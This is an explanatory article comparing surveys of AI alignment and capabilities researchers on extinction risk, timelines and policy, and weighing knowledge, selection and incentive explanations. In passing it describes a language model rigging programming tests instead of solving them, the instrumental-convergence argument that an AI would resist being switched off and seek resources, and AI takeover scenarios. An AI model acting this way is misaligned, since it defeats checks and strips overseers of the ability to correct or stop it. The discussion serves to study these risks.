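# Are AI alignment researchers more pessimistic than AI capabilities researchers? What the surveys show

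## The two groups of researchers and what counts as pessimism

AI alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their designers or users intend, while AI capabilities researchers study how to make those systems able to do more. People often claim that alignment researchers are more pessimistic, and above all that they give a higher probability to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People prominent in AI safety do report higher probabilities, but no survey compares the two groups cleanly.

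In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median answer of 25% among the 59 who agreed to publication. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, put a similar question to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median answer was 10%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

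Those two figures are hard to compare. The summit question had a deadline and didn't mention AI as the cause, while the AI Impacts question mentioned AI but had no deadline. They were also asked fourteen months apart, during a period of fast progress. Neither sample quite matches the group it stands for, since leaders in existential risk do not necessarily do alignment research, and most authors of machine-learning papers do not work at the companies that build the most advanced models. No large survey appears to have put the same question to random samples of both groups.

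### The work, and where it overlaps

Alignment researchers mainly work on making AI systems act as their designers or users intend. For example, one might give a trained language model programming tasks whose automatic tests it could cheat, count how often it rigs the tests instead of writing the program, then change something in the training and count again. Surveys often use the broader label "AI safety researcher", which also includes people who work on policy, security or misuse.

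Capabilities researchers mainly work on making AI systems able to do more, especially at companies that build frontier models, the most advanced models of the day. Much of this work is pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. A pretraining researcher might train a dozen small models on different mixtures of code, web pages and textbooks, compare how well each predicts text outside its training data, and recommend the best mixture for a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

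Some techniques serve both aims. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on it, because it offered a way to train a system toward goals nobody could write down as a formula. It also turned raw text predictors into chatbots that companies could sell. The rigged programming tests are a similar case. A model that cheats is both misaligned and a bad programming assistant, so the company also has a commercial reason to fix it.

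Researchers also move between the two groups. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led much of its work on reinforcement learning. He left for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which also develops AI models. Many alignment researchers stay at the frontier companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Asked in a filmed interview why he stays, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risks. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Both remarks come from a series described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

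The reverse case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his account of having spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. That work made him a capabilities researcher, although a reader who knew only his warning would probably assume he was a safety researcher. The comparison is meaningful only if the groups are defined by the work people do, because counting everyone who voices alarm as a safety researcher would make safety researchers more alarmed by definition.

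### Four meanings of "pessimistic"

Pessimism usually means giving a high probability to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. This probability is informally called "P(doom)". Someone can report a high P(doom) without being gloomy, because they may find some of the outcomes it covers partly tolerable. Several respondents in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* separated extinction from disempowerment, and some added that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survive it.

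People sometimes use "pessimism" to mean a short timeline, which is a forecast that AI will soon reach a stated level of ability. That level varies from survey to survey. The summit organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An early date on any of these definitions is pessimistic only if the person giving it expects the arrival to go badly, since someone who expects cures and cheap energy would consider it good news.

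A researcher can also be pessimistic about the technical problem, believing that nobody knows, or is close to knowing, how to make an AI system do what its makers intend if it is much more capable than they are. This belief about the state of the science leads to a forecast of disaster only when combined with assumptions about whether companies would build such a system anyway and whether anyone could correct it afterwards.

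Finally, the wish to slow development down is a preference about policy. It depends on values and on guesses about what rivals would do, as well as on any forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

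An invented person shows how far these can come apart. Lena is a pretraining researcher who expects machines to do nearly all office work by 2030. She is 95% sure that somebody will build AI more able than any human this century. If that happens, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the available alignment methods will fail on it. But she trusts institutions: she expects a failure to show itself early and governments to step in, and she gives only a 5% chance that a failure would run on until it became permanent. Her risk estimate is the product of the three:

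$$0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03$$

So Lena has a short timeline and is pessimistic about solving the technical problem, but her risk estimate is 3%. She also opposes a slowdown, because she thinks it would let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose she then watches governments mishandle an AI accident and raises the last factor from 5% to 50%. Her risk estimate rises to about 29%, though her timeline and her opinion of alignment methods haven't changed. She might still oppose a slowdown. Someone else could want a slowdown to protect people's jobs, while believing there is no chance of catastrophe.

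Some very senior capabilities researchers want to slow AI development, a position that popular accounts assign to alignment researchers. The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement in favour of pacing AI development, include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, whose job is to make models more capable. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. We can't tell from their signatures what probability they give to extinction, or when they expect human-level AI.

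### Averages and errors

Surveys of risk report two kinds of average, the median and the mean, which can differ greatly. Suppose five people estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer when they are ranked, is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, or 100 ÷ 5 = 20%. If the most worried person lowers their estimate to 32%, the mean halves to 10% but the median stays at 5%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried minority is. Comparing one group's median with another group's mean can therefore create a false gap or hide a real one.

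For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. According to Portfolio, 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who respond differ in opinion from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. For example, if worried researchers reply twice as often as unworried ones, the results will overstate worry no matter how many replies come in.

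Self-selection starts before anyone sends out a questionnaire, because people choose fields and events partly based on what they already believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, lists self-selection among the likely reasons why that audience's estimates differed from those of AI researchers.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than its subject. AI Impacts used three versions of its question about extinction in its 2024 survey, so anyone who quotes a figure for extinction should say which version produced it.

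### Whom the surveys have reached

The best-studied population is machine-learning authors, people who have published at a leading AI conference or journal. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the latest round, the team invited people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues, including the large conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This population includes both doctoral students with one paper on medical scans and heads of training teams at frontier companies. Machine-learning authors are therefore only a rough stand-in for capabilities researchers, and some of them do alignment research.

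The samples of safety researchers are small and come from gatherings or personal networks. The summit survey had 59 respondents, and an older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had 44 respondents who worked on long-term risks from AI. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of loosely structured interviews, the interviewer spoke only to people who already accepted, at least in part, that AI is an existential risk, and warned readers about this bias. Safety researchers also disagree about who belongs in such a sample. One commenter on the summit results objected that most guests came from a single cluster of ideas, which he guessed covers perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Someone from the organisers' side replied that this description was fair for an event on existential risk, but doubted that the event's reading list had swayed the answers much.

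The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that puts the same kinds of questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares those three groups, rather than alignment researchers with capabilities researchers.

Interviews with laboratory staff are another source of evidence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, produced the filmed series with Nanda and Phuong, for which it has recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It found its subjects through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania noted, concedes that the sample is not representative and leans toward members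 of safety teams. Journalists also report employees' views, as in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. That article relays a story with more than two dozen sources, and its account of fears inside the companies relies on people who were willing to talk to a reporter. Such interviews can show how someone reasons, but not how many colleagues reason the same way.

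Hardly any surveys have sampled the capabilities staff of frontier companies, the people the popular claim is about. Portfolio reported that the ESPAI team thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at these companies, because the companies have published less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. A pretraining researcher whose employer keeps the work secret may never receive an invitation.

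The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to reach such people with an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and it promises a report. The survey is mainly about how staff experience and disclose concerns, and participation is voluntary, so employees with a concern to disclose have the most reason to respond.

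## Four explanations of the difference

People who think alignment researchers are more worried usually explain the difference by knowledge, selection or incentives. The knowledge explanation is that alignment researchers worry more because they have studied the dangers, and the selection explanation is that they chose the field because they were already worried. The incentives explanation is that capabilities research attracts optimists, whose pay, status and self-respect then depend on the work being acceptable. Sceptics reply that there is less to explain than people suppose, because opinion varies widely within each group and the numbers people give in surveys may not reflect settled beliefs.

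A government that accepts the knowledge explanation should give alignment researchers' estimates extra weight, as it would other specialists' estimates. If it accepts the selection explanation, it should treat agreement among alignment researchers as much weaker evidence that they are right.

### Knowledge of the arguments

Field drew the knowledge explanation from his survey of 111 AI experts, in which the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety. He concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". In support he quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch of the field, such as computer vision. That doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in computer security.

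Many of Field's respondents didn't know about instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, an AI system told to keep a warehouse running at full capacity can't do so if somebody switches it off. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. Someone who has spent ten years making image classifiers more accurate may never have needed to think about this, because image classifiers don't make plans.

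Rob Bensinger made a similar case in *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (2022). He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI more capable than people. He thought that many machine-learning researchers hadn't heard the argument for danger in any detail, even though dozens of introductions to it existed. In his account, researchers who become convinced usually don't tell their colleagues, because talk of AGI sounds like science fiction and colleagues may hear it as an attack on their field. Scientists also have little tradition of holding back research because of its distant effects on society. So the next person to become worried sees no one else who seems worried and keeps quiet too. Bensinger thought the core problem was that "not enough information is transmitting fast enough", and he rejected informed disagreement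 and self-deception as the main cause.

Bensinger wrote this before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so worrying about it in public has become much less strange. If he was right about why the arguments spread slowly, they should have spread faster since then, and the difference between the two groups should have shrunk. But people can hear that famous scientists are worried without learning why, and many of Field's respondents still didn't know the basic terms a year or more later.

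The knowledge explanation accounts less well for people who have met the arguments and rejected them. *Analyze transcripts*, an analysis of interviews with AI researchers, found that participants were divided over whether the argument about instrumental incentives was valid. The most common objections were that designers wouldn't give an AGI a training objective that created such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Someone who raises these objections has at least roughly understood the argument. A defender could fairly reply that an hour's conversation is a poor substitute for years of study, but this reply makes the explanation harder to test, because any researcher who remains unconvinced can be said not to have studied enough.

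Capabilities researchers can also argue the reverse, that the most concerned people may worry more because they know less about how real systems behave. In Field's survey, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. But knowing more about one part of the subject doesn't show which group has the knowledge that matters for forecasting a catastrophe.

### Worry as a reason for joining

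Few people would spend a career preventing a disaster that they thought had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The organisers of the 2026 summit survey warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved dedicated work. titotal, a commenter on the results, argued that someone who thinks AGI is very far away also has less reason to become a leader in AI safety. He added that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". The summit therefore tended to leave out researchers who might have given lower estimates or later dates.

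A commenter on Bensinger's essay found the arguments for expecting disaster from AI weak, and thought their wide acceptance among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, "mostly reflects self-selection". People who find the arguments convincing keep discussing them, and the rest move on to other subjects. He proposed testing this by finding out what fraction of randomly chosen machine-learning researchers are persuaded by the standard introductions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has made a related complaint about which arguments get produced. He argues that a small and clever community has spent years looking for reasons to expect disaster from AI, while no comparable community has put the same effort into finding reasons against it. A newcomer who reads everything available could then come away too worried, even if every author was honest.

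Selection can produce a large difference between two groups that know exactly the same things. Imagine 10,000 people finishing degrees in machine learning, all of whom have read the same arguments. Of these, 2,000 put the risk at 30% and the other 8,000 put it at 5%, so the mean is 10%. One in ten of the worried people goes into alignment research, but only one in 200 of the others does. Alignment research then has 200 people who say 30% and 40 who say 5%. Its median is 30%, and its mean is

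$$\frac{200 \times 30\% + 40 \times 5\%}{240} \approx 26\%$$

The median for everyone else is still 5%, and their mean has barely moved, from 10% to 9.6%, so nearly all the distortion is in the small group of specialists. If the best available guess is the average of everyone who is equally well informed, the specialists as a group are now further from it than everyone else.

However, selection doesn't show that alignment researchers are wrong. Doctors who study epidemics presumably found them more worrying than other doctors did when they chose their speciality, and we still ask them about epidemics. How much weight alignment researchers' estimates deserve depends on why they were worried before they joined the field. If a good argument convinced them, they may be right and others may be slow to recognise the risk. Their estimates deserve less weight if they were anxious by temperament or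 had friends in the field. The selection explanation implies only that the number of worried people in the field is poor evidence of whether they are right.

### Optimism and incentives in capabilities work

The same process can affect the people who build AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and that people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly. Both groups' forecasts would then lean towards early dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise. AI Impacts notes elsewhere that even if forecasters' errors go equally in both directions, a group will look biased if only the most optimistic forecasters join it.

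"Optimistic" in that argument refers only to dates. To explain a difference in risk estimates, we must also assume that people who expect AGI soon and expect it to be catastrophic mostly decline to build it. That is plausible, but there are important exceptions. In the discussion under Bensinger's essay, one commenter pointed out that people who were among the first to take AI risk seriously founded or led OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI was founded partly because Elon Musk feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might do with AGI. Worry about AI can lead people into capabilities work if they think a more careless developer will otherwise build AGI first.

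People's beliefs may also change to suit their work after they start it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, describes this from his own experience in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Around 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of AI. He carried on with his research and felt good about it, partly because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed enough to start revising his timeline, and he came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

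Bengio thinks the delay was partly emotional, because researchers want to see themselves as doing good and so are tempted to find "comfort in reassuring arguments". In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had believed in might be catastrophic.

Bengio's story doesn't fit well with a simple version of the knowledge explanation, since he had met the argument years before it changed his mind. He studied it again after he revised his estimate of how soon it would matter. His story is also limited as evidence about incentives. He is a university professor, so he had his reputation and sense of purpose at stake rather than a salary from a frontier company. And because he did change his mind, we can't learn from his account how many others felt the same pressure and gave in to it.

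Another commenter on Bensinger's essay had worked in an AI laboratory at a large technology company, on systems that weren't much like AGI. He recalled that it was bad manners to bring up the dangers of AGI there, even at lunch, because it distracted people from the problem they were working on, implied that work they all cared about was harmful, and marked the speaker as part of an online crowd whose politics many colleagues disliked. He thought convincing arguments achieve little because most engineers take up a moral issue when the people around them reward it.

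Bensinger thought that money was "only a small part of the story". He argued that machine-learning researchers could discuss AGI much more than they did without putting their jobs at risk, and that many could easily find other good ones. This argument is strong for ordinary academics but weaker for employees with valuable shares in a frontier company. Still, hundreds of such employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so financial interest doesn't silence everyone.

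Incentives also affect alignment researchers. Their grants, jobs and standing among friends may depend on the danger being real, and a charity that raises money to prevent extinction has little reason to advertise a low estimate. Social pressure can also lead researchers to understate their estimates. One participant in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities, for fear of making the community look weird. Such incentives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether it is true. Bengio asked people on both sides, himself included, to look for self-serving bias in their own views.

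### Doubts about the difference itself

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the 2023 ESPAI and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The survey didn't clearly specify what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. If one respondent pictured a chatbot that helps a terrorist and another pictured a machine that outthinks every government on Earth, their percentages would be estimates of different risks.

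Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the same survey and declined to take part. He objected that some questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. On this view, a figure such as 5% is a quick reaction to an unfamiliar question, and comparing it with an alignment researcher's 25% treats it as more precise than it is.

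Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied to such critics that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Some suspected bias because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, whose members often worry about extinction. Grace pointed out that she had written at length about the counterarguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also reports significant steps to reduce bias and measure what remained.

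Sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, have taken the criticism further. One argued that most machine-learning researchers hold no belief that a probability of extinction would describe. On this view, they distrust long theoretical arguments without direct evidence, so they don't consider extinction among the possible futures. When surveyed, they will give a number, but it won't guide what they do. Many people in AI safety are puzzled that someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone would carry on building it. The sceptic's argument would help to explain this, because that person may never have believed the 10% in the way they believe everyday facts.

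The second part of the sceptical case is that "alignment researchers" don't hold one opinion. Answers to the summit survey ran from 5% to 95%. One participant in the discussion of its results distinguished at least five camps with different outlooks, including one around MIRI, one that campaigns for a pause, one in academic machine learning and one around Anthropic. A survey's result will depend on which camps its respondents come from. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, which collected the views of 17 people, complained that most of them seemed to work for AGI companies, for the large funder Open Philanthropy, or for its close allies and grantees.

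These criticisms are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the difference, but not its existence. Vague questions add noise, but noise alone shouldn't make one group's answers consistently higher than another's when both answer the same question. Field gave both kinds of researcher the same statements, and his safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics or industry staff with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers were only 9% of his respondents, and most came from a single fellowship, so this is weak evidence about the size of the difference, but it does suggest that wording doesn't explain all of it.

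### Which explanations fit together

The knowledge and selection explanations could easily both be true. A student might hear an argument, become a little worried, take a job in alignment as a result, read more, and become more worried. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. We can't tell which by comparing the two groups, because either explanation would make belief more common among the specialists.

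Incentives can also cause ignorance. If it is embarrassing to bring up AGI at lunch, a capabilities researcher will hear fewer of the arguments, and their survey answers will look like those of someone who just happens not to know them. Both explanations would then be correct, but better introductions to the arguments would do little for people who had reasons to avoid them, though they would help people who merely lacked the information.

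A sceptic can accept any of the other explanations if they think only that the difference is smaller than it looks, but not if they think there is no real difference. The knowledge and selection explanations still have conflicting implications for how much weight alignment researchers' estimates deserve.

Such explanations are hard to separate, as an earlier attempt shows. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compared public predictions made since 2000 by researchers working directly on AGI with those of other AI researchers. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI eighteen years earlier. Grace considered three causes. AGI researchers might be underestimating how long their own project would take, a common error called the planning fallacy. They might be close enough to the work to see something others had missed. Or people who expected early success might have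 been more likely to go into AGI research.

Grace then asked how the predictions would be distributed under each explanation. The planning fallacy might shorten every waiting time by the same proportion, for example by half. Selection would make AGI researchers' predictions look like the early end of other AI researchers' predictions. Expertise might produce a narrower range, or leave out dates that well-informed people know to be wrong. All of these would give similar graphs, and all roughly fitted the data. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, but she couldn't tell how much of the eighteen-year difference it explained.

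The same problem applies to risk estimates, so measuring the difference more precisely won't be enough to explain it. More useful evidence includes what people believed before they joined a field, whether they change their minds after learning the arguments, and whose past forecasts came true. The table shows what we should expect to find if each explanation were the main one. Some of these predictions follow less strictly than others, because few of the people quoted above said what would prove them wrong.

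| | Knowledge | Selection into safety | Optimism and incentives in capabilities work | Difference overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the risk gap** | Large overall, but small between people who know the arguments equally well | Large even between people who know the arguments equally well | Largest where pay and status depend most on building frontier AI | Small when similar people answer the same question; wide variation inside each group |
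| **Timelines** | No clear difference, unless safety researchers also know more about the pace of progress | Earlier dates from safety researchers than from machine-learning authors | Earlier dates from people building AGI than from other AI researchers | Heavy overlap; much of any difference due to definitions |
| **Sensitivity to wording** | Mostly among people new to the arguments | Gap survives a change of wording | Gap survives, and may grow when a question implies blame for one's own work | Changes in wording move answers about as much as the choice of group does |
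| **Who enters and who answers** | Worry mostly begins after people study the subject | Worry mostly begins before people join the field | Optimists join capabilities work; worried staff leave or keep quiet | Results change a good deal with the guest list or mailing list |
| **Effect of learning the arguments** | Estimates rise and stay higher | Little average change among randomly chosen researchers | Least change among people with most to lose | Small, unstable changes |
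| **Forecasting record** | Safety researchers more accurate | Safety researchers no more accurate than others with the same information, and too alarmed on average | Capabilities researchers too early on dates and too hopeful about harms | Neither group consistently better |

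## How far apart the estimates of catastrophic risk are

In the newest surveys, the median risk estimate is 25% among safety leaders and 10% among machine-learning authors, a ratio of 2.5. Older surveys give ratios from two to six, depending on which safety researchers answered and what they were asked. Opinion also varies so much within each group that about a quarter of machine-learning authors gave estimates at or above the safety leaders' median.

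### Machine-learning authors from 2016 to 2023

ESPAI is designed to reach researchers regardless of what they think about risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team writes individually to every author it can contact from a fixed list of conferences and journals. It deliberately keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders, to give people with no strong feelings about AI a reason to reply.

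In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page of the survey. The team shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, so the people who see a given question still represent everyone who took part.

| Round | Authors invited | Responses | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% |
| 2022 | About 4,271, from two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% |
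| 2023 | About 20,000, from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 addresses, from six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a different question, which asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best. Someone who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive could answer 5% for the worst outcome while believing that its overall chance was lower.

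Since 2022 the team has also asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and serious loss of human power. This general question doesn't assume HLMI and has no deadline. Of two other versions, one adds a deadline and the other specifies loss of control as the cause. In 2023 the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%.

Researchers' estimates vary widely around the median of 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore gave a figure of 70% or more, which people usually associate with the most pessimistic alignment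 researchers.

Many of those who gave substantial risk estimates weren't pessimists about AI as a whole. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Multiplying the two shares gives

$$0.68 \times 0.48 \approx 0.33$$

About a third of all respondents expected HLMI to turn out well on balance but also saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. It is as reasonable to call these respondents hopeful as it is to call them worried.

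### The December 2024 round

Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question in December 2024. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 estimates was 18.2%. 51% of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. SMARTmania reports the same pooled mean, rounded to 18%, and the same number of answers.

The median estimate therefore doubled in a little over a year, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median can stay at 5% until half the respondents give 10% or more, then jump to 10%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the version of the question, so a modest shift could easily have pushed it past half.

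It is harder to tell how much a 10% risk worries the people who report it. In the same survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

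Portfolio argues that the two findings are compatible, since a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still think mostly about other problems. That is true, but someone who believed there was a 10% chance of losing everything would normally name that concern first. The 3% figure therefore gives some support to sceptics who doubt that the risk estimates express settled beliefs. However, an open-ended question also measures what comes to mind first, which may be whatever was in the news that week.

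Respondents also disagreed about policy. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current pace. But support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% between the two rounds.

A smaller poll gives some idea of opinion since then. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, 19.4% somewhat negative, and 9.7% extremely negative. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

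The 9.7% is the share of people who expect a terrible outcome, so it isn't comparable to the 10% median from AI Impacts, which is the probability that a typical author gives to one. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would normally expect something better, and so wouldn't choose "extremely negative". The 9.7% is also only ten people out of 103, which would give a margin of error of about six percentage points even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random.

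### Two surveys of safety researchers in 2021

In 2021, Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports their answers to two questions about the chance that the overall value of the future will be drastically lower than it could have been. For a loss of value caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. For a loss caused by too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean was 30%.

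Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in the same year. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%.

The surveys' different wording does not by itself explain these results. Clarke and his colleagues asked about catastrophes due to AI in general, including deliberate misuse and wars fought with AI, while Bensinger asked only about particular causes. If the same people had answered both surveys and applied the same standard of catastrophe, they should have given higher figures in Clarke's.

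Respondents to Bensinger's and Clarke's surveys may not have applied the same standard. Bensinger's wording clearly covers a future in which billions of people live comfortably but humanity has missed most of what it could have achieved. Specialists often use "existential catastrophe" to cover that too, but the phrase is easily taken to mean everyone dying. Respondents who read it that way would have given Clarke lower estimates.

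The two surveys also reached different people. Bensinger worked at MIRI, where researchers have been among the most pessimistic in the field, while Clarke's invitations went to governance researchers as well as technical ones. And only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied, compared with 56% for Clarke. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the 73 people who ignored Bensinger's survey would have given a mean of 13%. The mean for everyone he invited would then have been

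$$\frac{44 \times 40\% + 73 \times 13\%}{117} \approx 23\%$$

This equals Clarke's result. Nobody knows what those 73 people thought, and some of Clarke's invitees didn't reply either, so the calculation shows only that modest differences in who answered could explain the whole discrepancy. Bensinger's figures may also have been the unusual ones. A commenter on his results pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys on roughly similar questions had all produced notably lower estimates.

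The size of the gap depends heavily on which of these surveys is used. Machine-learning authors had a median of 5% in 2022, compared with 10% for safety researchers in Clarke's survey and 30% for the higher median in Bensinger's. Someone could therefore cite a respectable survey to argue either that the two groups nearly agree or that they are very far apart.

### The summit survey of February 2026

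At the Summit on Existential Security, the mean risk estimate was 34% and the median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, including nine people who gave 70% or more.

The attendees' comments show that they had different outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

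The distinction between extinction and disempowerment can change an estimate several times over. A safety researcher who took part in the online discussion of the results put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these imply a chance of roughly

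$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

that a takeover in the next decade leads to extinction. So the same person could appear in a newspaper as someone who expects AI to take over with a probability of 35%, or as someone who gives extinction a 9% chance.

Some of the risk that attendees had in mind may not concern alignment. When attendees were asked how the field should redirect its efforts, 73% wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. An AI that follows a dictator's every order is aligned with its user, but a permanent dictatorship might well count as human disempowerment. An attendee who fears that outcome could give a high risk estimate without being very worried about the technical problem of alignment.

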